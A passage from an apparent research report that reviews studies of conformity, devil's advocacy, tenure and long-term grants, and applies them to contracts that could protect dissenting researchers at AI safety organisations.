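Asch also tried taking the ally away. In one version, the ally joined the majority partway through, and the student's errors rose to about the level seen without an ally. In another, the ally left the room, supposedly for an appointment, and errors rose by less. An organisation that presses a dissenter into recanting may therefore do more to silence her colleagues than one that lets her resign without recanting.

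Asch's students faced no penalty for disagreeing beyond embarrassment. Stanley Schachter's *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951) examined how groups treat a member who won't give in. Schachter set up student clubs, placed three assistants in each, and had the clubs discuss how to treat a young delinquent. One assistant agreed with the group, one disagreed at first but later agreed, and one disagreed to the end. Asked whom they would rather lose if the club had to shrink, members were harshest on the assistant who had disagreed to the end. They rated the one who had changed position about as favourably as the one who had agreed throughout. Rejection was stronger in clubs whose members were keener to belong.

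That last finding could matter for organisations whose staff join because they believe in a cause. Many people at AI safety nonprofits have given up higher salaries to work there and spend their evenings with their colleagues, so disapproval may hurt them more than it would hurt an employee who only wanted a job. It may also hurt staff more at a company where they believe they are building something historic.

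### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation might appoint a devil's advocate to get the benefits of dissent without anyone suffering for it. The advocate argues against the prevailing view whatever he believes, so nobody has a reason to penalise him for his arguments. If this worked as well as real disagreement, organisations would have less need to protect heterodox researchers.

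*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. Groups discussed a personal injury case, with one member arguing for a minority position. In some groups he sincerely held that position. In others, the group knew he had been told to argue for it, and either knew that he agreed with it, knew that he disagreed, or did not know what he thought. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed his own arguments.

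One plausible explanation is that people treat an assigned objection as an exercise. They hear the devil's advocate out, acknowledge his points, and carry on as before. A colleague who really thinks they are wrong is harder to dismiss because she will still disagree after the discussion ends.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, found a similar difference with a more realistic sample of 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Participants worked on a decision in groups of three. In some groups all three had privately favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one had disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured which further information the groups asked for, because groups tend to look for information that supports their existing preference.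 Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made groups less confident that they were right and so gave them more reason to look at opposing evidence.

Neither experiment shows that better information led to better decisions, but a later one comes closer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck, Mojzisch and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member knew only some of the facts, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the right one more often, even if all three had started out wrong, and did better still if one member had preferred the right candidate from the start.

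This is good evidence that a mistaken dissenter can be useful, but only for problems where the members of a group have something to learn from each other, as they did in those groups. Evaluation teams are often in that position. One person may have seen an odd test result while another knows how the company trained the model. Two people who have read the same papers about the distant future may argue at length without either learning anything.

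Devil's advocates can still be useful. Charles Schwenk's review of earlier experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that people generally decided better after a devil's advocate had criticised a plan than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. An organisation with no sincere dissenters on a question may well gain by appointing a devil's advocate. But a company that dismisses an engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe, then assigns a loyal colleague to argue her side, has probably replaced her with a less effective critic. The same is true of a nonprofit that drops its only sceptic about extinction and schedules a debate on the subject instead. Some government agencies instead give sincere objectors a written procedure for raising their objections.

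### How far these groups resemble a research team

Most of the people in these experiments were strangers who spent an hour or two together, and nobody there could promote them, assess their grant applications or write them a reference. The percentages therefore don't show how many researchers at a given institute are hiding their opinions. They may not even apply to students today. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, reviewed 133 experiments of Asch's kind from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

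The experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. If a student won't contradict strangers about the length of a line, a researcher has at least as much reason not to contradict the person who decides whether to renew her contract. But colleagues who have worked together for years may trust each other enough to argue without taking offence, and scientists are supposed to be used to disagreement.

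A more serious difference is that Asch's students could see the right answer, whereas a researcher estimating the chance of a catastrophe cannot. Students who gave the wrong answer were nearly always going along with the group despite what they saw. But if several competent colleagues disagree with the researcher, that is real evidence that she has made a mistake, and changing her mind may be sensible.

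As an invented example, suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at first, and each researcher has a 70% chance of getting it right. One researcher says yes and three say no. If all four reached their answers independently, the chance that the dissenter is right is about 16%. If the other three all took their view from the same influential paper, they count as one opinion, and the chance that she is right rises to 50%.

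Before deferring to her colleagues, a researcher needs to know how they came to agree. In a small field where people have the same mentors, reading lists and funders, three opinions may not be worth much more than one. She should also tell the others what she originally thought, even if they persuade her. If she only adds her name to the consensus, the next person to arrive will count four opinions on that side, even though she adopted hers from the other three. A survey that asks people only what they believe would miss this, because she now sincerely holds the consensus view.

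### What professors expect their tenured colleagues to do

Researchers can't test the effect of job security in laboratory groups, but they can at universities, where some staff have tenure and others who do much the same work do not. The best-known study is *Is tenure justified?* (2007), by Stephen Ceci, Wendy Williams and Katrin Mueller-Johnson. They surveyed 1,004 faculty members, chosen at random from top-ranked American institutions, and asked how colleagues would typically behave when faced with various dilemmas.

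Some of the dilemmas were about dissent, such as a professor wanting to teach a course that colleagues disliked or research a controversial topic, and others were about whistleblowing. The survey compared expectations about assistant professors, who are usually still working towards tenure; associate professors, who already have it; and full professors, who have tenure and hold the highest ordinary rank.

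The faculty thought full professors were more likely to insist on their academic freedom than anyone below them, including associate professors with tenure. If tenure makes people bold, the big change should come earlier, when an assistant professor becomes a tenured associate professor. In their answers, promotion to full professor predicted who would exercise academic freedom better than tenure did. Answers differed little between men and women or between types of institution, and behavioural scientists, whose work often attracts this kind of controversy, answered much like everyone else. Ceci and his co-authors concluded that the results challenge the idea that tenure can be justified by the academic freedom it fosters.

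The survey also found that respondents thought other people were more likely to exercise academic freedom than they were themselves. This suggests that respondents were overestimating their colleagues' courage, since those colleagues gave less flattering answers about themselves. If each member of a department believes that the others would speak up if they disagreed, each will take silence as agreement, and the whole department can come to believe in a consensus that does not exist.

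The survey's most obvious weakness is that it measured beliefs about behaviour rather than behaviour itself. Among the critics who replied in the same journal, Greenberg and Billings (2007), in *In defense of the tenure system*, did not dispute the findings but pointed out that survey answers do not always match real experience. They had used the tenure system to defend people, and few of those cases resembled the dilemmas in the survey. That is a fair point, but cases that reach a formal defence are also unusual, since a professor who quietly drops a controversial project never needs defending.

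*Scientific psychology and tenure* (2007) is harsher. It objects to the statistical analysis, to drawing strong conclusions from a single study, and to reporting results on a scale with no clear meaning for policy. The last objection is important for anyone thinking of copying tenure. If faculty rate full professors somewhat higher than associate professors on a scale of boldness, a university still doesn't know whether that means one extra person in a hundred speaking up or thirty.

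Other critics accepted the pattern but explained it differently. Ruscio and Kelly-Woessner (2007) argued that job security is only one of the things a professor weighs when deciding whether to exercise academic freedom. She also has other career goals, and may want to be able to move to another university. An associate professor has a secure job but still hopes for a promotion, and her senior colleagues will have a say in it. On this account, tenure removes one reason for silence, but the hope of promotion remains a reason until she becomes a full professor.

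*The constraints of academic politics are not violations of academic freedom* (2007) makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that tenure exists to stop administrators from outside the community of scholars from dismissing people arbitrarily. It was never meant to protect a professor from her colleagues' disapproval, so the survey's findings about peer pressure are irrelevant to tenure's value. History partly supports this, since the early American case for tenure was largely about trustees. But the argument defends tenure by narrowing its purpose. A researcher deciding whether to publish does not much care whether the person who might damage her career is an administrator or a fellow scholar.

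The title of another commentary, *Tenure is a necessary not a sufficient condition for controversial research* (2007), is perhaps the best reply to the survey. The commentary argues that professors may avoid controversial research even with tenure, because they care about their careers or want people to like them, but that without tenure they can lose their jobs. Its example is the United Kingdom, where universities had dismissed or suspended professors over politically controversial issues.

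The survey cannot show whether rank alone would have been enough to make full professors bold, because the bold ones also had tenure. Testing this would require studying full professors who could easily be dismissed. A few British cases do not settle the question either, since they don't show how many professors stayed silent or how many spoke without being punished. The results fit both the theory that tenure is necessary and the theory that it makes little difference.

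In their reply, *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson agreed that more research was needed and that tenure had many important benefits, but held that fostering academic freedom was not one of them, at least as top-ranked universities practise tenure. This claim goes further than the evidence. Their survey does show that academics, who have spent years watching colleagues receive tenure, do not expect it alone to make a colleague brave.

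An AI safety company could imitate tenure by promising a researcher that it won't dismiss her for five years, while her manager continues to decide her pay, her promotion and her project's computing power. She would then be in much the same position as a tenured associate professor, who can still be denied promotion. The same contract might make researchers more willing to speak up at a nonprofit with a flat hierarchy and fixed pay scales, because it has fewer rewards to withhold, but nobody has tested this.

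### Professors on their own silence

People who are asked about themselves don't have to guess about their colleagues. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark, Lu and colleagues interviewed 41 professors in 2021 to find out which conclusions they considered taboo. They then surveyed 470 professors about ten of these, on subjects such as race, sex differences and gender identity. For each conclusion, some respondents were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false.

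Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, and as much fear of the consequences of speaking, including being fired. This is surprising because their universities can dismiss them only for stated causes. They may know of tenured professors who lost their jobs after a controversy, or they may be overestimating a small risk. Either way, a protection is unlikely to change what people say if they don't believe in it.

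Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true also reported more self-censorship. This can distort a field's impression of its own opinions. In a hypothetical department of 100 people, 40 believe a conclusion and 60 reject it. If a quarter of the believers and three quarters of the others state their views openly, a newcomer will hear from 10 people who believe it and 45 who reject it. She will think that 18% of the department believes the conclusion, when 40% does.

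Most of the professors opposed punishing colleagues on moral grounds for their research conclusions. They also reported contempt for people who petition journals to retract papers on moral grounds. People in a department can therefore fear each other even though most of them would behave well if someone spoke up. A small number of hostile colleagues may be enough to cause the fear, or people may underestimate how tolerant others are.

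Professors who had censored themselves may have been especially keen to answer a survey about censorship. Ceci and Williams were among the survey's co-authors, so it is not fully independent of the earlier one, although it used a different method. It also compared different people at a single moment. Tenured professors are older and have passed a selection process that may favour cautious people, so they might have been even more fearful without tenure. Checking this requires following individuals through the tenure decision, as studies of publication records do.

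The taboos in psychology are also not much like the disputes in AI safety. A psychologist who discusses race and intelligence may fear being seen as a bad person, while an AI researcher who doubts a colleague's test is more likely to fear being seen as incompetent or disloyal. Some disagreements in AI safety do become moral ones, though. People who think AI could kill everyone may think a colleague who dismisses the danger is reckless, and people who think the danger is a fantasy may see a call to stop development as an attack on patients who need new medicines.

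### Which opinions are risky in AI research

Interviews with AI researchers give some idea of which opinions they hesitate to express, but not of how many hesitate. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR AI published in 2024, describes 17 conversations with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to give their own views and not defer to others. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI system takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Not all of the other eight took a position.

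When asked about the field's mistakes, some interviewees said AI safety had been too insular or had too little independent thought. Some blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race between them. Others thought its calls for a pause in AI development were unhelpful, or that its extreme views had put people off. Each of these opinions could be unwelcome at some organisation in the field.

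The interviews show that this disagreement existed and that people would discuss it with a sympathetic interviewer. Many let him quote them by name. But he had chosen people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation whose members are known for their pessimism, although several interviewees criticised it. The sample therefore left out most people who think the subject is overblown and some who think the situation is nearly hopeless.

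A more recent study went beyond the safety community. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews covered whether AI systems might soon do AI research themselves and so produce better and better successors at a rapidly increasing pace, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

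All the company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work. One was impressed by how openly the company's leaders talked about their worries and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said even colleagues who don't believe in human-level AI join these discussions. The same researcher said people at universities feel they can't talk about it without losing funding. A PhD student said anyone who raised such ideas in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley.

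The same opinion can be ordinary at one institution and embarrassing at another nearby. A student who expects an intelligence explosion is unorthodox in a sceptical university department but would be conventional at some companies, where a sceptic might be unorthodox.

The remark about funding, however, came from someone at a company describing academia, and may be out of date or unfair. The academics interviewed attributed their scepticism instead to AI's long history of unfulfilled promises and to peer review, which rewards people who find faults. One professor said that academics who don't criticise are assumed not to know enough. A student ridiculed in that setting may have faced prejudice, or may have made a bad argument that the listeners had heard before.

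The openness at the companies is also less impressive than it sounds, because an employee takes no risk by talking about an intelligence explosion when the chief executive does the same at meetings. A better test of a company's tolerance is how it treats people who say that it should stop its work, or that its public warnings are mostly advertising. Field and colleagues did find one encouraging sign, which is that the researcher who praised his or her company's leaders also disagreed with the more dramatic view of an intelligence explosion and expected change to be gradual. But this is mild dissent, and it does not imply that the company should do anything differently.

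Self-selection also makes it difficult to compare academia with the companies. Participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies, so people on each side may agree with one another mainly because of who chose to join. People who work among others with the same opinion rarely have to censor themselves, so an organisation could report excellent morale and complete freedom of speech and still have no one who would object to a serious mistake.

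Field and colleagues do not claim that their interviewees represent AI researchers as a whole. They invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to take part, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One person developed the main categories for analysing the interviews, and nobody else checked them. Participants could review their quotations before publication, which probably made them more willing to talk but also let them remove anything that might annoy an employer. The interviews took place about a year before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, so they can't show whether company staff still feel as free to talk.

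### The survey that does not yet exist

No one appears to have surveyed a representative sample of AI safety staff about whether they have withheld a view and what they feared would happen if they shared it. Two groups have tried to collect some of this information from volunteers.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI company employees. In June 2026 it was still recruiting staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta for an anonymous survey developed with Coventry University. The survey asks how companies handle concerns, what stops employees from speaking up and whether they know where to take a concern. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it will not compare or rank the companies.

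The survey's main strength is its anonymity. Every question is optional, including which company a person works for, so a frightened employee can take part without revealing much. But anonymity also creates the survey's main problem, because AIWI has to work out who is really an employee. It plans to ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer and to look for contradictory answers. It promises not to collect metadata, but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey to detect impostors. These statements may be compatible if they refer to different kinds of metadata, but a worried employee who reads the small print might decide not to take part.

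The Institute for Classical Dialogue has asked interns and junior staff at AI safety organisations to fill in a four-minute questionnaire about staying silent. Asking junior people is a good idea, since they have the least security and may be sitting opposite someone whose papers they studied as students. But the institute tells them in the invitation that rank is the strongest predictor of self-censorship, that silence is a systemic failure and that managers' promises of an open door are largely ineffective. Respondents therefore know what answer the researchers expect.

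When a survey relies on volunteers, its result can be far from the true rate even if everyone answers honestly. For example, if 200 of the 1,000 people who work for a group of AI companies have withheld an important concern, the true rate is 20%. If those 200 are afraid of being identified, perhaps only 5% of them respond, compared with 15% of everyone else. The survey then finds that 10 out of 130 people, or about 8%, have withheld a concern. But if they are angry and glad that somebody has finally asked, 30% of them might respond, compared with 10% of the others. The survey then finds 60 out of 140, or about 43%.

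A company could largely avoid this by letting an outside body survey all its staff during working hours, with a guarantee that managers would never see individual answers. The surveyors could ask about specific events, such as whether someone had decided in the past year not to raise a concern about a test result, and what the concern was. They would need to ask about both fears that the company is ignoring a danger and doubts that a danger is real, because staff may keep quiet about either.

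## Career and grant data on job security

Publication records cover far more people than any survey, and they don't rely on researchers to report honestly on their own courage. Economists and data scientists have used them to compare what researchers publish before and after they get a secure job or a long grant. The records show whether secure researchers try new things, stop working or carry on much as before, but not what a researcher held back.

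### What professors publish after tenure

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. They examined the papers each professor published from five years before tenure to five years after. They left out the humanities, where a tenure case often rests on books.

Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and usually peaked the year before the award. After tenure, professors in laboratory-based disciplines, such as biology and chemistry, went on publishing at about the peak rate, while rates fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. The trend changed at tenure whether professors received it six or 14 years after their doctorate, so age alone does not explain the change.

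These records give limited support to critics' frequent claim that tenure creates sinecures, which are paid posts that involve little or no work. Only a tiny fraction of professors stopped publishing after tenure, and far more doubled their output. In the laboratory disciplines, most professors published more per year after tenure than before, while in the others most published less. The comparison is slightly biased in tenure's favour, because the years before tenure include the slow start of a career. A laboratory director also has grants to renew and students to publish with, so she is under pressure to publish even when her university can't dismiss her. A safety researcher who works alone on theory is more like a mathematician, and her employer should probably expect her to publish somewhat less once her job is secure.

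Tripodi and colleagues also measured the citation impact and novelty of professors' papers. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year. They counted a paper as novel if the most unusual pairs of journals it cited appeared together in reference lists less often than chance would predict.

After tenure, professors published a smaller share of highly cited papers and a larger share of novel ones. They tended to publish their most cited paper before tenure and their most novel one afterwards. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds took up a topic that was new to them and about a third dropped an old one, though nearly everyone kept at least one earlier topic.

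The increase in novelty was small, however. In an analysis that compared each professor's papers over time and adjusted for subfield, papers published after tenure were 1.6 percentage points more likely to count as novel. When the analysis adjusted for journal instead, the increase was 0.7 points. Tripodi and colleagues also saw novelty rise gradually, with no obvious jump at tenure, whereas the number of papers changed abruptly. The gradual rise could come from age and experience, or it could come from tenure, because a bold project started in the first year after tenure may take several more years to publish.

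To see whether tenure itself mattered, the researchers compared the professors with similar people without tenure. Some had earned doctorates in the same subject and year but had not received tenure by the end of the period. Others had moved to Britain, Germany or France, or had joined American government organisations such as national laboratories. Two large universities also supplied staff records covering employees who were not eligible for tenure. Publication rates in all these groups changed smoothly, without the sharp turn seen among the professors.

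That is good evidence that the tenure process affects how much people publish. But the comparisons did not cover novelty, so scientists at a national laboratory may also do more novel work as they get older. Everyone in the main sample had won tenure, so the data exclude anyone who failed to get it because of an unpopular paper. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), Tripodi suggests that organisations that want innovation should give people some security. That is reasonable, but the authors describe their findings as correlations.

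A study of economists is less encouraging. In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep followed 980 economics and finance professors who had worked at leading American departments for ten years after tenure, instead of five. Their annual output fell by about 30% in the first two years and by another 15% over the next eight. The number of "home runs", papers among the 10% most cited of their year, fell by 30% and then by another 35%. Ten years after tenure, the average economist was producing about 40% fewer papers and 55% fewer home runs than at the peak.

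Papers in the bottom 10% for citations became more common over the same period. Tenured economists were also no more likely than before to work with new co-authors, publish in new journals or enter new areas.

Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline. Universities tend to award tenure after a run of successes, so the next few years will usually look worse even if the professor works just as hard. In the raw figures, these economists published only about 0.02 fewer papers a year in the five years after tenure than in the five years before. The gap is about 0.13 papers a year after adjusting for the calendar year and differences between people, compared with output of a little over half a paper a year shortly before tenure. (A paper with one co-author counts as half a paper for each economist.) But home runs kept falling long after any effect of a lucky run should have worn off.

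Brogaard and colleagues found that economists had fewer great successes after tenure. They conclude that tenured economists take fewer risks, since bold research should produce more great successes as well as more failures. This reasoning depends on how likely bold projects are to succeed. Suppose a safe project has a 20% chance of great success, while a bold one has a 10% chance but would matter far more if it succeeded. A professor who switches to bold projects after tenure will have half as many great successes despite taking more risk. Brogaard and colleagues partly tested this by counting only the top 5% of papers, and found a similar decline. But discoveries that change a whole field are so rare that a sample of 980 people would hardly show a change in their frequency.

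### Why novelty is not dissent

Novelty and citation counts are both poor measures of dissent. A paper that cites a journal of fish biology alongside a journal of banking would probably count as novel, but it might not annoy anyone. If a safety researcher applies her field's standard test, cites all the usual papers and finds that her employer's main safeguard doesn't work, her paper would count as conventional, although it is the kind that could get her fired. An unpopular paper may collect hundreds of citations from people attacking it, or none because colleagues prefer to ignore it.

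A better measure would start with claims that an employer, a major funder or most of the field has publicly endorsed. Readers who did not know a paper's author or date would judge whether it supported or contradicted each claim. Researchers could then compare people who had just received a secure contract with similar people still waiting for one. If the share of papers contradicting an endorsed claim rose from 5% to 12% in the first group and from 5% to 6% in the second, job security would seem to have raised that share by about six percentage points.

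The readers would have to count contradictions in every direction. At a company, these might include findings that its models are more dangerous than it admits, and at a nonprofit, findings that the danger is smaller than its donors believe. The measure would still miss unpublished papers. An employer could help by keeping a list of the drafts its researchers abandoned and asking an outsider to find out why.

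Neither team of researchers attempted anything like this. The survey by Ceci and colleagues came closer to dissent, but it recorded only expectations.

### Long grants with a lenient first review

A secure salary is of limited use to scientists who can't pay for their experiments. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but strongly advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into that one anyway. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if it had failed. It succeeded, and when he applied for renewal in 1984 the reviewers told him they were glad he hadn't followed their advice. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

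The story shows only that expert reviewers can reject a very good idea. Many other scientists have presumably ignored their reviewers and been wrong, but they don't write memoirs about it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses the story to introduce a more systematic comparison of grants from the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private nonprofit.

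A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Hughes institute funded "people, not projects". It usually appointed scientists for five years, normally renewed them at least once, and let them abandon a project that wasn't working. For a renewal, a scientist submitted her five most notable papers and a short plan, then defended her work before a panel of eminent scientists without Hughes appointments. If the institute did not renew her appointment, it funded her for another two years while she looked for other support.

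The first review was more lenient than the second. About 16% of scientists lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second. A scientist's performance during the previous term helped predict the result of the second review, but not of the first. This is close to the contract in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

A fair comparison was hard to find because the institute chose people who were already outstanding. The study began with 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still needed money from the NIH or elsewhere. The researchers removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 Hughes scientists and 348 prize-winners. They then estimated each person's chance, p, of a Hughes appointment from facts such as earlier successes,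 funding and career stage, and gave each prize-winner a weight proportional to p/(1 − p). A prize-winner with an even chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. The researchers then compared how much each group's output changed from before the appointments to after them.

By this method, a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%. It led to 55% more papers among the 5% most cited, and 97% more among the 1% most cited. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They changed topics more, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers.

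Successes and failures both increased among the Hughes scientists, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Among the tenured economists, only failures increased. One possible reason for the difference is that the Hughes scientists still had a demanding second review ahead of them. Their output did not start to diverge from the comparison group's until four or five years after their appointments. A director who judged such a scheme after three years would have seen no benefit and might have cancelled it.

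Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the institute may have been good at choosing scientists who were about to do bold work anyway. The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. Hughes scientists also had larger budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. They received long terms, freedom, expert feedback and generous funding together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

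The study also provides little evidence about people who could lose their salary the following month. Candidates already had to be tenured or on the tenure track, so the institute was adding secure research money to jobs that were mostly secure.

When Hughes scientists applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize-winners, so support from one funder did not make others more generous. The reviewers may have disliked the more exploratory work, or the scientists may have written careless applications because they didn't badly need the money.

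### Eminent scientists and the people who stay away

Job security protects the people who dominate a field as well as those who disagree with them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. They used software that groups papers by content to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had recently worked, and compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

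After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, and other people published more. An earlier version of Azoulay and colleagues' study put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. Most of the growth came from people who had been working in other subfields, not from the scientist's established rivals. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some people with good ideas seem to have avoided the subfield while its leader was alive.

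Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leaders had kept outsiders away by controlling grants and journals. They think outsiders did not want to challenge such an eminent person, and most of the new arrivals did enter subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Control seems to have mattered more after the scientist's death, when fewer outsiders entered if the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

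A tenured outsider may be just as reluctant, since she fears spending years on an argument that nobody will take seriously. Job security might make the problem worse if an organisation gives it only to its founders and best-known researchers, because they will dominate for longer. A safety organisation that wants new ideas should probably give some of its secure posts to people from other fields or people who have criticised its approach.

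These results may not apply to AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending them to sciences structured differently from biomedical research, which has thousands of specialised subfields that an outsider can enter. The newcomers also did not necessarily disagree with the scientist who had died, since someone who brings a new technique to an old question may confirm what that scientist believed.

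### What scientists give up in order to publish

If researchers accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, an organisation can offer security at a lower cost than its salary bill suggests. Comparing different people could hide this trade-off, because the best scientists may get both high pay and freedom. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoids the problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person.

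Stern gives two reasons why pay might differ at companies that let scientists pursue and publish their own research. Scientists may accept less money because they enjoy the freedom. But a company whose scientists take part in open research may also hear about useful discoveries earlier, and may share the profits with them as higher pay. Aghion and colleagues took from his work an estimate that scientists accept 20–30% less pay for this freedom, which implies that the first effect is stronger. At 25%, a scientist who could earn $200,000 in a restrictive job would accept $150,000 in a freer one.

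An average like this hides large differences between people. *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports that some would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others wanted a lot. Those who saw publications mainly as a way to get a better job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Scientists with greater ability and better training asked for more. These findings suggest that a company's safety team could become quiet without any manager suppressing a paper, because a company that restricts publication and pays everyone the same premium will mostly attract people who don't much mind the restriction.

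These studies are about life scientists, and AI companies pay some researchers far more. The studies also concern the freedom to publish in general, so they don't show how much salary an AI researcher would give up for the freedom to publish findings that embarrass her employer.

### Contracts that a safety organisation could offer

No AI safety organisation appears to have publicly offered its researchers a full set of tenure-like terms in 2025 or 2026. Some professors who work on AI safety have tenure, but only under their university's ordinary rules. A company or nonprofit could still write most of the protection that tenure gives into a contract.

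An AI safety organisation could begin by offering researchers rolling five-year contracts. Each year, the employer either adds another year or gives notice, and a researcher who receives notice keeps her post for the remaining years. An ordinary five-year contract protects her well at first, but by the fifth year she is as worried about renewal as anyone else. With a rolling contract, she always has at least four years left when she decides whether to publish.

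The Hughes institute is only a partial model for a portable grant. It paid for its scientists' research while they stayed at their universities, but to prevent bidding wars it made them resign their Hughes appointments if they moved during their first term. A scientist who fell out with her university could therefore lose her Hughes money by leaving. A grant intended to protect dissent should let researchers move to any competent organisation that accepts them, after a short check that they can do the work there.

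Guaranteed exit pay gives a dismissed researcher time to find another job. She should receive it without having to sign a non-disparagement agreement, since otherwise she would be paid to stay silent. In the earlier example, a researcher weighed a benefit from speaking up worth four months' pay against a 15% chance of losing 40 months' pay, an expected loss of six months' pay. One year of exit pay reduces that expected loss to 4.2 months' pay, so she still says nothing. Two years reduces it to 2.4, and she speaks. If the employer also pays people who resign, they can leave in protest more easily, though the organisation may then lose its critics faster.

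The employer could also ask outsiders to judge whether the researcher's work is good enough. The director might name one reviewer and the researcher another, and those two could choose a third. She would submit a few of her best papers, as Hughes scientists do, so that nobody could mark her down for publishing little. At least one reviewer should come from a neighbouring field, such as statistics or computer security, because reviewers from a small field may all dislike the same opinion.

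A researcher's contract could list the only causes for which her employer may dismiss her. These might include inventing data, harassing colleagues, leaking dangerous information and persistently failing to work. An opinion would never be a cause, nor would "loss of confidence", which can mean almost anything. The employer would have to state the charge in writing and prove it to people outside her chain of command.

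Each arrangement leaves some way to penalise her:

| Arrangement | Penalty it removes | Penalty it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling five-year contract | Sudden dismissal and quiet non-renewal | Dull projects, less computing power and no promotion |
| Grant that follows the researcher | Loss of research money after a dispute with an employer | Loss of access to the employer's models, and refusal when the grant ends |
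| Guaranteed exit pay | Sudden loss of income | Loss of the post itself, and of unvested shares unless the contract covers them |
| Review by outsiders | A manager's claim that unpopular work is poor work | Prejudices that the whole field shares |
| Dismissal only for listed causes | Dismissal for an opinion or for no stated reason | Strict enforcement of a rule that other people break freely |

The contract guarantees a researcher's job for five years, but not her project. A director might object that five years is too long in AI, where her speciality could be obsolete in two, but she can change topics, as about two thirds of the newly tenured professors did to some extent within five years. The director needs some power to move people to more urgent work. To stop him from using it as a punishment, the contract could let her appeal to the outside reviewers if he reassigns her soon after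 a dispute.

In a fast-moving field, the employer itself may not last five years. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied AI and other large-scale risks, in 2024. A contract with a small nonprofit gives little protection if the nonprofit runs out of money, so it should keep the funds for the notice period in a separate account that creditors and later directors cannot access.

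People may also become more cautious while they are trying to earn security. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi says the long probation before tenure is a strong incentive to "avoid projects that are more likely to fail". A safety researcher who spends six years pleasing her managers may have lost the habit of disagreeing with them by the time her job is secure. Employers can avoid most of this by offering a secure contract at hiring or after one year, and by choosing people for what they published elsewhere. They will then make more hiring mistakes, and each mistake will cost more to correct.

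### What security costs

In this illustrative example, a research post costs $300,000 a year, including salary, taxes, office space and some computing. Funding it permanently requires an endowment of $7.5 million if the organisation can safely spend 4% of the endowment each year, or $10 million if it can safely spend only 3%. Funding it for five years costs $1.5 million, ignoring interest and pay rises. With $30 million, a donor could therefore endow four posts at the 4% rate or pay for 20 posts for five years.

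The endowment gives researchers more independence than the five-year posts, because once the donor has irrevocably given the money, neither the researcher nor her director has to please that donor again. With the five-year posts, they will soon need to ask for more money. But 20 people can cover more approaches than four, and a young field may not know which four people it will want to hear from in 2050.

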